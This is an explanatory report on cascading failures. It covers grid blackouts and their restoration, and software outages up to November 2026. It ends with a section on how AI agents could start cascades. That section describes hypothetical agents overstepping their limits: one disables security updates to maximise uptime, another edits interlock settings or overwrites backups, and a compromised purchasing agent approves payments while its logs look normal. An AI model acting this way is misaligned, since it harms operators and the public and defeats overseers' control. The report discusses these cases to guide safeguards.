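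Owners don't always have to choose between the two. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that ENTSO-E's panel found some Spanish plants disconnected in 2025 without the short delay that would have let a brief voltage spike pass. Others disconnected at voltages below the required limit. Correct settings would have kept these plants running longer, within the limits they were required to withstand.

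### Load shedding and islanding

When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls. Load shedding restores the balance by cutting customers off in stages, since cutting too many at once would push the frequency too high. Spain has eight stages, which trigger between 49.5 and 48 hertz. The first two disconnect pumps that fill reservoirs, and the other six disconnect blocks of ordinary demand.

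Load shedding couldn't stop Spain's high-voltage collapse in 2025, and the CNMC thinks shedding may have made the problem worse by lightening the load on the lines. Disconnecting a district may also cut off solar panels that are supporting the grid, so ENTSO-E's panel recommends equipment that first checks which way power is flowing. Extra inertia wouldn't have prevented the collapse either, since Iberia still fell out of sync with the rest of Europe in the panel's simulations. However, Titz and colleagues found that inertia lowers the risk of other severe blackouts.

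If load shedding fails, islanding may save the areas outside the collapse. In 2003, according to Modern Power Systems, areas with many high-voltage lines absorbed the power swings and kept the collapse from spreading further. Other areas had enough generation of their own to separate completely, often with the help of fast load shedding. Direct-current links also protected some areas because, unlike ordinary lines, they don't pass on frequency disturbances.

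During the 2025 Iberian blackout, Spain's grid disconnected automatically from France's, and ENTSO-E reports no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists this separation among the things that worked well.

A grid cascade also runs out of equipment to spread through. A disconnected line carries no current, so it can't overload, and a generator that has shut down can't fall out of sync with the others. Once every link across a boundary is disconnected, electrical disturbances can't cross it. But other services that need power can still fail.

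### How to restart a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A black start gets round this in stages:

1. Operators open switches across the dead network, so that power will go only where they send it.
2. A station that needs no outside electricity, often a hydroelectric plant, starts up using its own batteries or a diesel generator.
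3. It energises a line to a larger station, which can then start.
4. Operators connect customers in small blocks. Too much demand drags the frequency down and can shut the island off again, while too little leaves the lines lightly loaded and the voltage high.
5. When two islands match in frequency, voltage and phase, operators join them. The larger island can take on bigger blocks of customers.
6. The process continues until the islands cover the whole country.

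The people restarting the grid must be able to talk to each other. While it is down, substations need batteries to operate their switches and report readings, and those batteries last only hours. After that, someone has to drive there with a generator and fuel, so a restart gets harder the longer it takes.

Restoring power is much easier when a neighbouring grid is still running. Part of the French connection was carrying power again by 13:35 on the day of the Iberian blackout, about an hour after the collapse, according to ENTSO-E (2025). Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight black-start islands working by 15:30. But black-start attempts failed in several areas, including Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those areas from neighbouring zones. In Portugal, the two black-start stations succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier failures.

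According to Power Magazine, the panel also found that voice communications failed at local distribution companies and power stations, though the national operators' own systems kept working. Solar generation that nobody could control made some islands unstable. The panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't depend on public networks.

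| Blackout | Time to restore supply |
|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Up to four days in parts of the United States; rolling cuts for more than a week in parts of Ontario |
| Italy, 2003 | More than 18 hours for the last customers |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to four days, with no black start needed |
| Portugal, 2025 | About 12 hours for the main grid |
| Spain, 2025 | About 15½ hours for the main grid, and 18½ hours for 99.95 per cent of demand |

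The last Spanish figure comes from Red Eléctrica (2025). These times are short partly because most of the equipment was intact. They are weaker evidence of how well the plans would work without help from a neighbour.

In October 2026, the Spanish press reported on an inspection by the CNMC, which had examined nine hydroelectric stations and one distribution company. According to González's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (2026), the regulator called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever fully tested the process. Some stations in the plan weren't available when operators needed them, so others had to replace them. Qué!'s *La investigación del apagón de la CNMC* (2026) adds that plans were out of date. The national procedure dates from 2009, although a 2017 European regulation requires regular equipment tests and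 a review of the plans at least every five years.

### What could keep the power off for weeks?

Damaged transformers are the most obvious reason recovery could fail. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and a replacement can take a year or more to arrive. A grid can work around the loss of a few transformers, but not the loss of most of those that supply a region. An ordinary overload cascade rarely does this much damage, because relays disconnect the equipment first. The danger is greater if someone has disabled the relays or set them wrongly.

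New failures can also undo the repairs. *Enhancing robustness of interdependent network under recovery based on a two-layer-protection strategy* describes a percolation model in which some nodes in two dead networks are revived, but those outside the largest connected piece fail again, and so do their partners in the other network. A small black-start island is also fragile, since losing one line or generator can shut it down. If the original cause is still present, such as a control program that keeps sending the wrong order, each restart may fail in the same way.

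If the control software is corrupted, engineers may also have to rebuild the system from clean copies before they can trust its readings. They can operate switches by hand in the meantime, as Italian staff did in 2003, but this takes many people and working telephones. A company that has automated its substations may no longer have enough staff who know how.

Finally, each sector may be waiting for another. Repair crews need roads, fuel and phones, and all of these need electricity.

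### When repairs depend on other networks

Danziger and Barabási (2022), in *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*, argue that the dependence of one system's recovery on another system is better documented than the instant cascades in most theories of interdependent networks. They found no convincing evidence that a cascade in one infrastructure has caused a cascade in another, but investigators recorded at least 85 cases of recovery dependence after Hurricane Sandy. For example, some flooded roads had electric drainage pumps that couldn't run until the power came back, while crews needed the roads to repair the power lines.

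In 2019 Danziger and Barabási collected records of more than 5 million American power cuts from utilities' online outage maps. At most utilities, the number of repairs rose in proportion to the number of outages 95 per cent of the time. During large events, such as severe storms, repairs fell well below that proportion.

A shortage of crews could explain that, so the researchers looked at Tropical Storm Imelda, which flooded parts of the Houston area in September 2019. More than 95 per cent of outages over 30 kilometres from a flooded road ended within ten hours, but 40 per cent of those within 5 kilometres of one lasted longer. An area-wide shortage of crews should have slowed repairs everywhere. But the flooding could also have damaged nearby electrical equipment more severely, so the comparison doesn't prove that blocked roads caused the entire delay.

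#### The trap in the model

In the model, working nodes break at a constant rate and crews repair broken ones at another. If R is the repair rate divided by the damage rate, the broken fraction of the network settles at

F = 1 / (1 + R).

Now let two networks support each other's repairs. If w is the working share of the supporting network and c is how strongly repairs depend on it, the broken fraction becomes

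F = 1 / (1 + R[1 − c(1 − w)]).

When c is 1, repairs stop completely if the supporting network is dead. For two random networks, w follows from the percolation formula for a single network, w = (1 − F)(1 − exp(−aw)), where a is the mean degree. (The published text defines the corresponding term as the chance that a link does not lead to the main component, but the equation needs the opposite.) With a mean degree of 4 and c equal to 1, this gives:

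| R | Broken nodes without coupling | Broken nodes with coupling | Damage beyond which the pair never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 5% | 74% |
| 5 | 17% | 21% | 71% |
| 3 | 25% | 37% | 65% |

At R = 20, coupling makes almost no difference in normal conditions. But if a disaster breaks more than 74 per cent of the nodes in both networks, neither can repair the other and both stay down, which Danziger and Barabási call a "catch 22". Someone who saw only ordinary faults would have no reason to suspect that this state existed.

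The physical damage has to be very large. The model counts broken equipment separately from equipment that has only lost its supply, which works again once the fault upstream is fixed. So even a nationwide blackout is far from the trap if it leaves nearly every transformer and generator intact.

At R = 20, the permanent trap disappears if crews can work at 2 per cent of their normal speed without help from either network. But recovery could be slow. If a repair normally takes a day and new damage is negligible, two completely broken networks would need about two weeks to become connected again at 2 per cent of normal speed, and about three days at 10 per cent. Stored diesel, satellite phones and staff who can work from paper plans could therefore shorten an outage from weeks to days. The evidence from Houston supports the idea that damage to one network slows repairs to another, but it doesn't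 show that a country could fall into the trap.

### Do blackout records warn of something larger?

The largest blackouts are thousands of times the size of small ones. According to Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, Carreras, Dobson and colleagues found that blackout sizes follow a power law. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* finds that in North American records beginning in 1984, the chance of a blackout exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to that size, so losses of more than 10,000 megawatts are about a tenth as common as losses of more than 1,000.

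If this holds, blackouts between 1,000 and 10,000 megawatts add up to about as much lost power as those between 100 and 1,000. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* concludes that the larger blackouts carry much more of the total risk. That is right if harm grows faster than size, as it may when no working area nearby can send help. In that case, a planner who prepared only for the typical blackout would miss most of the risk.

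*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists similar curves for New Zealand, China, Norway and Sweden, where the frequency of blackouts falls even more slowly as their size increases. If curves this flat continued indefinitely, the average blackout size would be infinite, because ever-larger events would keep adding to it. A real grid can't lose more than its total demand, so the curve must bend somewhere, but we can't tell where from records of smaller blackouts.

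The simple rule that a blackout ten times as large should be ten times as rare doesn't account for the barriers between grids. The North American blackout of 2003 cut 61,800 megawatts. One ten times as large would cut 618,000 megawatts, which is most of the peak demand of the United States. Three main grids supply that demand, and only direct-current links join them, so an overload couldn't spread from one grid to another in the usual way.

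#### Why are the largest blackouts so large?

Carreras, Dobson and colleagues conjecture that the heavy tail arises because grids drift towards the edge of a runaway cascade. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* casts some doubt on this. It argues that a grid in such a state should have exponentially distributed gaps between blackouts, and finds that the real gaps don't fit that distribution.

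*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) suggests a simpler explanation, which is that blackouts vary so much in size because cities do. It compares the number of customers affected by American blackouts from 2002 to 2018 with the populations of American cities. The two tails have exponents of 1.31 and 1.37, a difference within the margins of error. On this account, a large blackout may mean only that the power failed in a large city, so we can infer little about the branching ratio from the tail.

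Not all models produce a power law. Titz and colleagues' simulations produced all-or-nothing blackouts, and Kornbluth and colleagues find that the pattern depends on the lines' spare capacity and the rule for removing overloaded lines. So although the historical curve is good evidence against assuming that the worst blackout has already happened, we can't use it to estimate the chance of a nationwide collapse.

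The bigger problem here is that these records mostly measure megawatts or customers lost, whereas a catastrophe depends on how long the outage lasts. The 2023 review also covers 14 years of restoration times at the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs high-voltage lines in the northwestern United States. Very long restorations were somewhat more common than even a power law predicted. But one line can be out for weeks while customers get power by another route, so these times don't show how often a region stays dark for that long.

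### Would most people die in a year without power?

The most extreme estimates come from a debate about electromagnetic pulses (EMP), the bursts of energy that a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would send towards the ground. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told a hearing that the two estimates of how many Americans would die within about a year were two thirds and 90 per cent, according to Power Magazine. Peter Pry, a member of the EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study the threat, also testified that nine in ten could die, and included a severe solar storm as a possible cause, as Washington Free Beacon's *Hearing* reports.

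There is little support for these figures. Woolsey said that the commission's 2008 report dealt with the matter only briefly. Another witness, Lowell Wood, gave the reasoning in testimony quoted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*. He argued that if the power stays off for more than a year, farmers miss the harvest, refrigeration and transport stop, and the country has to live with the technology of the 1880s. The United States had about 50 million people in 1880, roughly 15 per cent of today's population and close to the share who would survive under the highest estimate. But this comparison does not model how people would behave, and it leaves out relief from abroad, rationing, migration and partial repairs.

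Most of the technical dispute is about whether the power would stay off for a year. *Testimony of Dr. George H. Baker before the Senate Homeland Security Committee* cites Soviet nuclear tests that damaged generators, substations and cables, along with laboratory tests of modern equipment. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds, reached milder conclusions. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic pulse threats to America's electric grid* (2019) objects that EPRI modelled an explosion at 200 kilometres instead of 75, which lowers the peak strength of the first pulse by about 65 per cent. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2017), written from the commission's side, accuses EPRI of misinforming policymakers.

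That article also cites past blackouts that began with damage to less than 1 per cent of the system. These show that a small fault can spread widely, but they aren't evidence for a year-long outage, because the equipment survived and supply returned within days. An EMP might destroy equipment across a whole continent at once, which would be a common-cause failure rather than a cascade.

Puerto Rico is a better example of a long outage. Hurricane Maria wrecked its grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited almost a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months or so, a little under 0.1 per cent of the population. The outage did not cause all of those deaths, and the island received fuel, food and engineers from outside. A whole country without power might get much less help. The case suggests that weeks or months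 without electricity can kill thousands of people, but it does not support the claim that most of the population would die.

### Which safeguards could an AI error reach?

An AI agent that gives a control room bad advice doesn't change the voltage a relay measures. Other defences are easier to weaken, mostly because they depend on plans and records.

| Safeguard | What an AI error would normally leave intact | What it could impair |
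|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Devices that act on their own measurements | Their settings, if an agent calculates or installs them |
| Load shedding | Automatic disconnection at a set frequency | The choice of customers in each block |
| Islanding | Breakers that open when two areas lose step | Plans for where to split the grid and how much power to keep in reserve |
| Black start | Hydroelectric stations that staff can start by hand | Maintenance schedules, fuel orders and restart instructions |
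| Repair | Spare equipment and crews with their own radios | Damage maps, stock records and the order of repairs |

Mistakes in the right-hand column may stay hidden for years. For example, an agent scheduling maintenance might take two black-start stations out of service in the same week. Each booking would look reasonable, and the overlap would cause no trouble unless there was a blackout. The CNMC has asked Red Eléctrica to prevent such overlaps, which people can also create without AI. A restart drill would probably reveal the problem, but nobody had carried out a full one in Spain.

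For recovery, an AI agent's access matters more than its intelligence. Engineers still have backups to restore if the agent can change only the live control system. If it can also overwrite the backups, one error could cause an outage and remove the quickest way to end it.

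## Have software failures crossed sectors, and did AI cause any of them?

AI agents act through software, so an ordinary software failure is a closer precedent for an AI error than a tree touching a power line. Such failures have disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. In the best-documented cases, however, the affected organizations either had the same fault in their computers or lost the same supplier, and the damage didn't pass back and forth between sectors. No public evidence shows that an AI agent caused any of the large American outages of November 2026. Some people blame AI indirectly, for setting off a rush to install security fixes. That explanation is plausible for the bank outages but doesn't fit every outage.

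### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund's program began selling 75,000 S&P 500 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

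High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

A branching ratio gives a rough idea of this feedback. If each contract the program sold changed hands n times in the next minute, it added n to the volume, and the program then sold 0.09n more contracts. Ignoring all other trading, the selling sped up once n passed 11.

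The fall spread from futures to shares because some firms trade on price differences between the two, and others withdrew when their own safety limits tripped. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by about 3 p.m. most prices were back to sensible levels. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the trades. The regulators' account is incomplete, since a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders, including on that day.

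The flash crash was a cascade that didn't require sophisticated programs. It stayed within finance, and a very short trading pause stopped it. The pause worked partly because a market has no equipment to restart and exchanges can cancel mistaken trades, whereas a grid operator can't cancel a blackout.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and relies on frequent small updates to recognise new attacks. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one part of the software was designed to take 21 inputs but received only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st input. On 19 July 2024, a new update required the software to check that value. The software tried to read memory beyond the end of its input list, which crashed Windows. A separate bug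 in CrowdStrike's validation program had let the update through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters, so the effects were disproportionately large. Staff often had to repair computers one at a time, because a machine that crashes on starting up can't download a fix. About 99 per cent of the affected software was running again ten days later.

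This was a common-cause failure, since every computer that crashed had received the same faulty update. Some organisations then had internal cascades. Delta Air Lines, for example, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days as it struggled to match crews to planes. CrowdStrike now sends such updates out in stages, so that a bad one should reach fewer customers before someone notices.

### Amazon's cloud in October 2025

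Amazon Web Services rents computing power to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, two copies of one of its automated programs got in each other's way in northern Virginia. Amazon's own summary of the disruption describes the sequence. The programs maintained the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other Amazon services depend:

1. A planning program regularly drew up new lists of addresses. Three copies of another program put the lists into use.
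2. One copy checked that its list was newer than the current one, but then ran unusually slowly.
3. A second copy put a much newer list into use and began deleting old ones.
4. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new list with its old one.
5. The second copy deleted that list because it was old. DynamoDB now had no address, and the automation couldn't repair the error.

Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but other services had failed in the meantime. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost its connections to many of them. When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to restore so many connections at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to hold back new work and restart parts of the system. Full recovery took more than 14 hours, most of it after the original fault had been fixed.

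The failure cascaded inside Amazon, and recovery posed a problem much like the one that arises when grid operators reconnect too many customers at once. Amazon's customers, including British banks and the British tax authority, lost a shared supplier, but their own failures didn't cause further failures at Amazon.

### Microsoft, 12 November 2026

Microsoft's email and office services failed for many customers from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The outage affected 74 countries. It began in the gateway servers, which receive customers' traffic and pass it on.

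Microsoft had updated these servers in July. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that the update contained a bug that made tasks on a busy server wait for each other until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on machines with more processor cores. Microsoft missed the bug because it had mostly tested the update on weaker machines with fewer cores. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

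On 12 November, according to the final report Microsoft (2026) issued eight days later, some servers were down for planned maintenance, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers could normally have coped with all three conditions. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) describes the rerouting of traffic as routine. Microsoft's preliminary report had put the missing capacity at nearly 14 per cent and blamed an unrelated problem from the day before.

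When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved automatically to the others. If the total traffic stays the same, each working server's load depends on how many have failed:

| Share of servers out of action | Load on each remaining server, compared with normal |
|---|---|
| 14% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |

The failure spread because of a rule that protects customers when one server breaks, so each failure made the next more likely. Within two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive.

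Restarting the servers didn't help at first, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. Constantin reports that Microsoft's automatic recovery was not designed for such a broad failure, and that the usual ways of undoing a change didn't work quickly on one made months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour. Microsoft recovered within a day, but its experience and Amazon's both show that engineers may still have much to fix after they find the original fault.

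### The nationwide ground stop, 13 November 2026

The following afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped flights from taking off anywhere in the country. The problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*. The halt lasted more than four hours, longer than any since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

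The failure began in a telecoms network that the contractor L3Harris operates for the FAA. In a statement on 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, the devices that direct data through a network. The company had recently upgraded one circuit from copper to fibre, which made the incompatibility worse. The resulting flood of messages overwhelmed the network.

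*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports FAA figures showing that routers made roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That is little for a modern network, but it destabilised ageing equipment. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide planes between airports. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked two sites: a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, and radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas. Flights resumed at about 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA cautions that the ground stop didn't directly cause all of the cancellations.

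Blocking two sites fixed the problems at centres across the country, which suggests a cascade rather than a fault already present everywhere. The failure also crossed sectors, spreading from communications to aviation. It could not spread back, because a cancelled flight adds no messages to the network.

The ground stop was a protective measure, much like load shedding. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House committee that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's instruction was to act if there was any doubt about safety (Mitchell (2026), *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic*). Controllers landed 3,500 planes during the outage. A system that can stop safely avoids the danger of a failure, but the disruption is still expensive, and this one stranded travellers for days.

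#### Who was to blame?

Bedford told the House hearing on 1 December that the trouble had begun weeks earlier. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), a technician from L3Harris tried to install a router at El Dorado on 21 October and failed. On 13 November the technician tried again, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line was preventing the router from working properly. The technician forced the change through, and signals flooded the network over a backup copper line.

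Duffy gave a slightly different explanation a day later as the only witness at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Preventing the Next Ground Stop* hearing.

| Who | Main cause given |
|---|---|
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible |
| The router's maker | The router worked as the installer had configured it |
| Bedford | Bad installation on a faulty fibre line |
| Duffy | L3Harris misconfigured the router, creating a loop of data |

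These explanations could all be partly true. A faulty line could have made the router unstable, a forced installation could have put it into service anyway, and an incompatibility could have let the messages multiply. The parties disagree mainly about who is responsible, and each has a reason to emphasize someone else's role. L3Harris has asked the router's maker to change its software. Duffy has asked the department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had failed to provide its test logs.

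Both sides accept that monitoring was too weak. The Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) reports that Duffy told senators L3Harris's technicians at El Dorado weren't properly equipped to watch for problems, and that the FAA should have supervised its contractor more strictly. L3Harris has promised better monitoring. As in Ohio in 2003, people lost time because they couldn't see what was happening.

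Failures like this are older than AI agents. Hanson recalls a 2009 outage that delayed 820 flights after a technician from the company Harris misconfigured a router. NPR notes that contract workers stopped flights across the United States in 2023 by deleting critical files.

### JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency

On Monday 16 November, a fault at JPMorgan Chase disrupted online banking and payments for hours. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank reported delays to transactions involving Chase (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*). A payment between two banks needs both to be working, so a failure at one can delay the other's customers even if the other's computers are working normally. But Bank of America and Wells Fargo also suffered outages that week (Forlini, 2026, *A failure of implementation*), so they may have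 had separate faults.

Chase blamed a software bug in systems on its own premises and said it had no evidence of a cyberattack. An FBI official traced the problem to software the bank had released earlier that day.

The classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, also failed that week, and less information is available about this failure than about the others. Forlini says the affected system was used for internal communications. The NSA has published nothing like Microsoft's report, and outsiders can't inspect a classified network.

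Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay services failed during the same week. By then, people were looking for a common explanation.

### Did a rush to patch flaws found by AI cause the outages?

The *Washington Sun* reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that the outages came from rushed patches (software updates) for flaws that AI models had discovered. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that the story relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks.

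Two sources then supported parts of it on the record. A spokesperson for Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to the NSA outage and the banking outages. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that on 24 November the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed real-time AI security patching for banks' recent problems.

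The FAA, Microsoft and Chase officially attributed their outages to causes that don't involve AI, and Microsoft said AI agents weren't responsible. Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the *Washington Sun*'s main claim "misleading" because official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it. It rated the broader claim that AI-driven patching caused the whole wave of outages "unproven".

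Both sides' evidence is weaker than it looks. Warner's office and the newspaper's sources may not be independent, since both may have relied on the same conversations in Congress. Moynihan presumably knows why Bank of America's systems failed, but he may know less about other banks', and "we were improving security" is a more flattering excuse than "we made a mistake". Chase's explanation and Warner's could both be correct, because "a software bug" describes how a system failed but doesn't explain why the bank was changing its software that day.

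The evidence differs from one outage to the next:

| Outage | Did an AI agent cause it? | Did a rushed patch for a flaw found by AI cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft says no | Unlikely: the faulty update was more than three months old |
| Ground stop | No sign of it | Very unlikely: a technician was replacing a router as part of a modernisation programme |
| JPMorgan Chase | No sign of it | Plausible: the trouble followed a software release the same day, but nobody has shown that the release was a security patch |
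| NSA | No public evidence | Possible: Warner's office says a patch was involved, but little else is public |

Citing an unnamed contact in the technology industry, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on Fox News that AI programs which write and repair code might be overwhelming slower systems. In the same interview, he called the incidents "all individually unrelated" and said with "98% certainty" that they weren't a cyberattack. Gary Marcus, an AI critic and retired professor, told Lichtenberg that the companies were probably not being fully candid and that none of the incidents had been fully investigated. His point about investigations was fair in mid-November, but Microsoft has since issued its final report and Congress has held its hearings on the ground stop. Neither has implicated AI.

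#### Can unrelated failures have a shared cause?

Mullin's claim that the events were unrelated doesn't refute the patch explanation. A rush to patch could make failures more frequent at many organisations at once without any failure causing another, just as ice makes separate road accidents more frequent.

Whether four large outages in a week are too many to be chance depends on how often such outages normally happen. If they occur independently at a steady average rate of one a month, four will fall within seven days about once in 45 years. At three a month, it will happen about once a year. The true rate is hard to establish because nobody keeps an agreed list of what counts as a large outage, and journalists are more likely to report a bank outage in a week when flights have been grounded. The cluster is a reason to investigate a shared cause, but weak evidence that one exists.

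### How AI could cause outages without touching the systems

Even if the patch explanation turns out to be wrong about most of that week, companies are under real pressure to patch. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed a record of about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures that Stanciuc cites. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work with 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

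The route from AI to an outage would run like this:

1. AI models find flaws much faster than people did.
2. Attackers have similar models, so every organisation with a known flaw wants to fix it quickly.
3. Staff have less time to test each patch on the older systems it may affect.
4. More changes go wrong, and more of them go wrong in the same few weeks.

If each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, an organisation that installed 170 fixes in a month would have a 1.7 per cent chance of at least one such outage. With 1,400 fixes, the chance would be 13 per cent. If hurried testing also doubled the risk of each fix, the chance would be 24 per cent. These failure rates are invented, and few organisations need every fix that Microsoft issues, but the increase in volume alone could make outages much more common.

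Several people in the security business described this pressure after the November outages. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the outages to "a deluge of patches". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Most of them sell or promote security services, so they have an interest in the subject, but they also see how their customers work.

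All of this can happen without an AI agent having access to a bank's systems. The models involved may be better than any human at finding flaws, but keeping a bank secure and running takes more than that. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, pointed out that an AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else will break when someone fixes it. The person who approves the fix may not know what it will break either.

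Hurried changes also have causes other than AI. The FAA was replacing old equipment under a programme that predates the outages, and Representative Hank Johnson told Bedford that the agency risked confusing "speed with progress". In *What the hell is going on?*, Geller (2026) expects AI's discoveries to put further strain on businesses whose ageing systems were not designed for today's threats. If so, the organisations with the most fragile systems will also need to make the most patches.

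Delaying patches is also risky, because an unpatched flaw remains open to attackers. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse, and expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as software improves. Until then, an organisation can limit the damage by installing a patch on a few machines before the rest. That would probably have contained the CrowdStrike failure, which appeared as soon as computers loaded the update. It would have helped much less with Microsoft's July bug, which had no effect for three months.

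## By what routes could AI agents start or enlarge a cascade?

If a rush to patch did cause some of the outages of November 2026, AI contributed without touching the systems that failed. An agent with access to such systems could do harm more directly by making a wrong change, repeating one mistake at many sites, reacting badly to other agents, acting before anyone can stop it, or working for an attacker. The evidence for these routes ranges from measurements to invented scenarios. A safeguard that works against one route may fail against another. For example, a human approver might catch one agent's odd request but miss a loop between three agents whose requests all look reasonable.

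### A wrong action by an agent with authority

In the simplest case, a single agent has permission to change something important, such as a breaker setting or the configuration of a cloud service, and makes the wrong change. It may have misread the situation or taken its instructions too literally. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent whose job is to maximise a system's uptime. The agent turns off security updates because they require restarts, which interrupt uptime.

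Few language models seem to control heavy equipment directly. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cyber security agency CISA and its partners, sorts industrial systems into levels, from sensors at the bottom to office networks at the top. At the lower levels, companies typically use small predictive models to spot faulty equipment or balance loads. Language models are mostly in the office networks, where they may work on data copied from the control systems. Five months later, however, the Five Eyes agencies wrote that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors".

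An agent in an office network can still affect equipment through its advice, schedules and alarms. CISA warns of false alarms that distract operators or cause needless shutdowns, models that become less accurate as a plant changes, and staff who forget how to run equipment by hand. It does not count how often these have happened.

Cloud systems are more exposed, because software already controls almost everything in them and one command can change thousands of machines. Permissions also tend to spread. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts and never reviews the decision. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then approve payments while the logs look normal.

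Under the N-1 rule, an agent that can open only one circuit is unlikely to start a cascade on an ordinary day, but the danger is much greater if one command can open twenty. Limits on an agent's authority should therefore cover the effect of its commands as well as their number. A useful rule would let the agent switch one circuit at a time, and only after an independent calculation shows that the grid could then withstand losing another.

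Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for an agent with narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval for risky steps and a way to undo its changes. Physical interlocks add protection that doesn't depend on the agent's software. A relief valve, for instance, opens at a set pressure whatever command the control program sends. An interlock gives much less protection if the agent can edit its settings. The last resort is manual fallback, which works only if enough staff still practise it.

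### The same mistake at many sites

Copies of one model share its blind spots. Suppose that 100 sites each use an agent with a 1 per cent chance of making a serious error on any given day, so that on average one site errs each day. If the errors are independent, the chance that 20 or more sites err on the same day is

Σ C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 20 to 100,

which is about 2 in 10²⁰. Even over the age of the universe, the chance of one such day would be only about one in eight million.

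Now suppose that 5 per cent of each site's error chance comes from a fault that all the sites share. The daily chance of that fault is

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

All 100 sites now fail together about once in 2,000 days, or every five and a half years. The average is still about one error a day, so operators could not detect this risk from the everyday error rate. A company that ran these agents for a year would have an 83 per cent chance of not seeing the shared fault.

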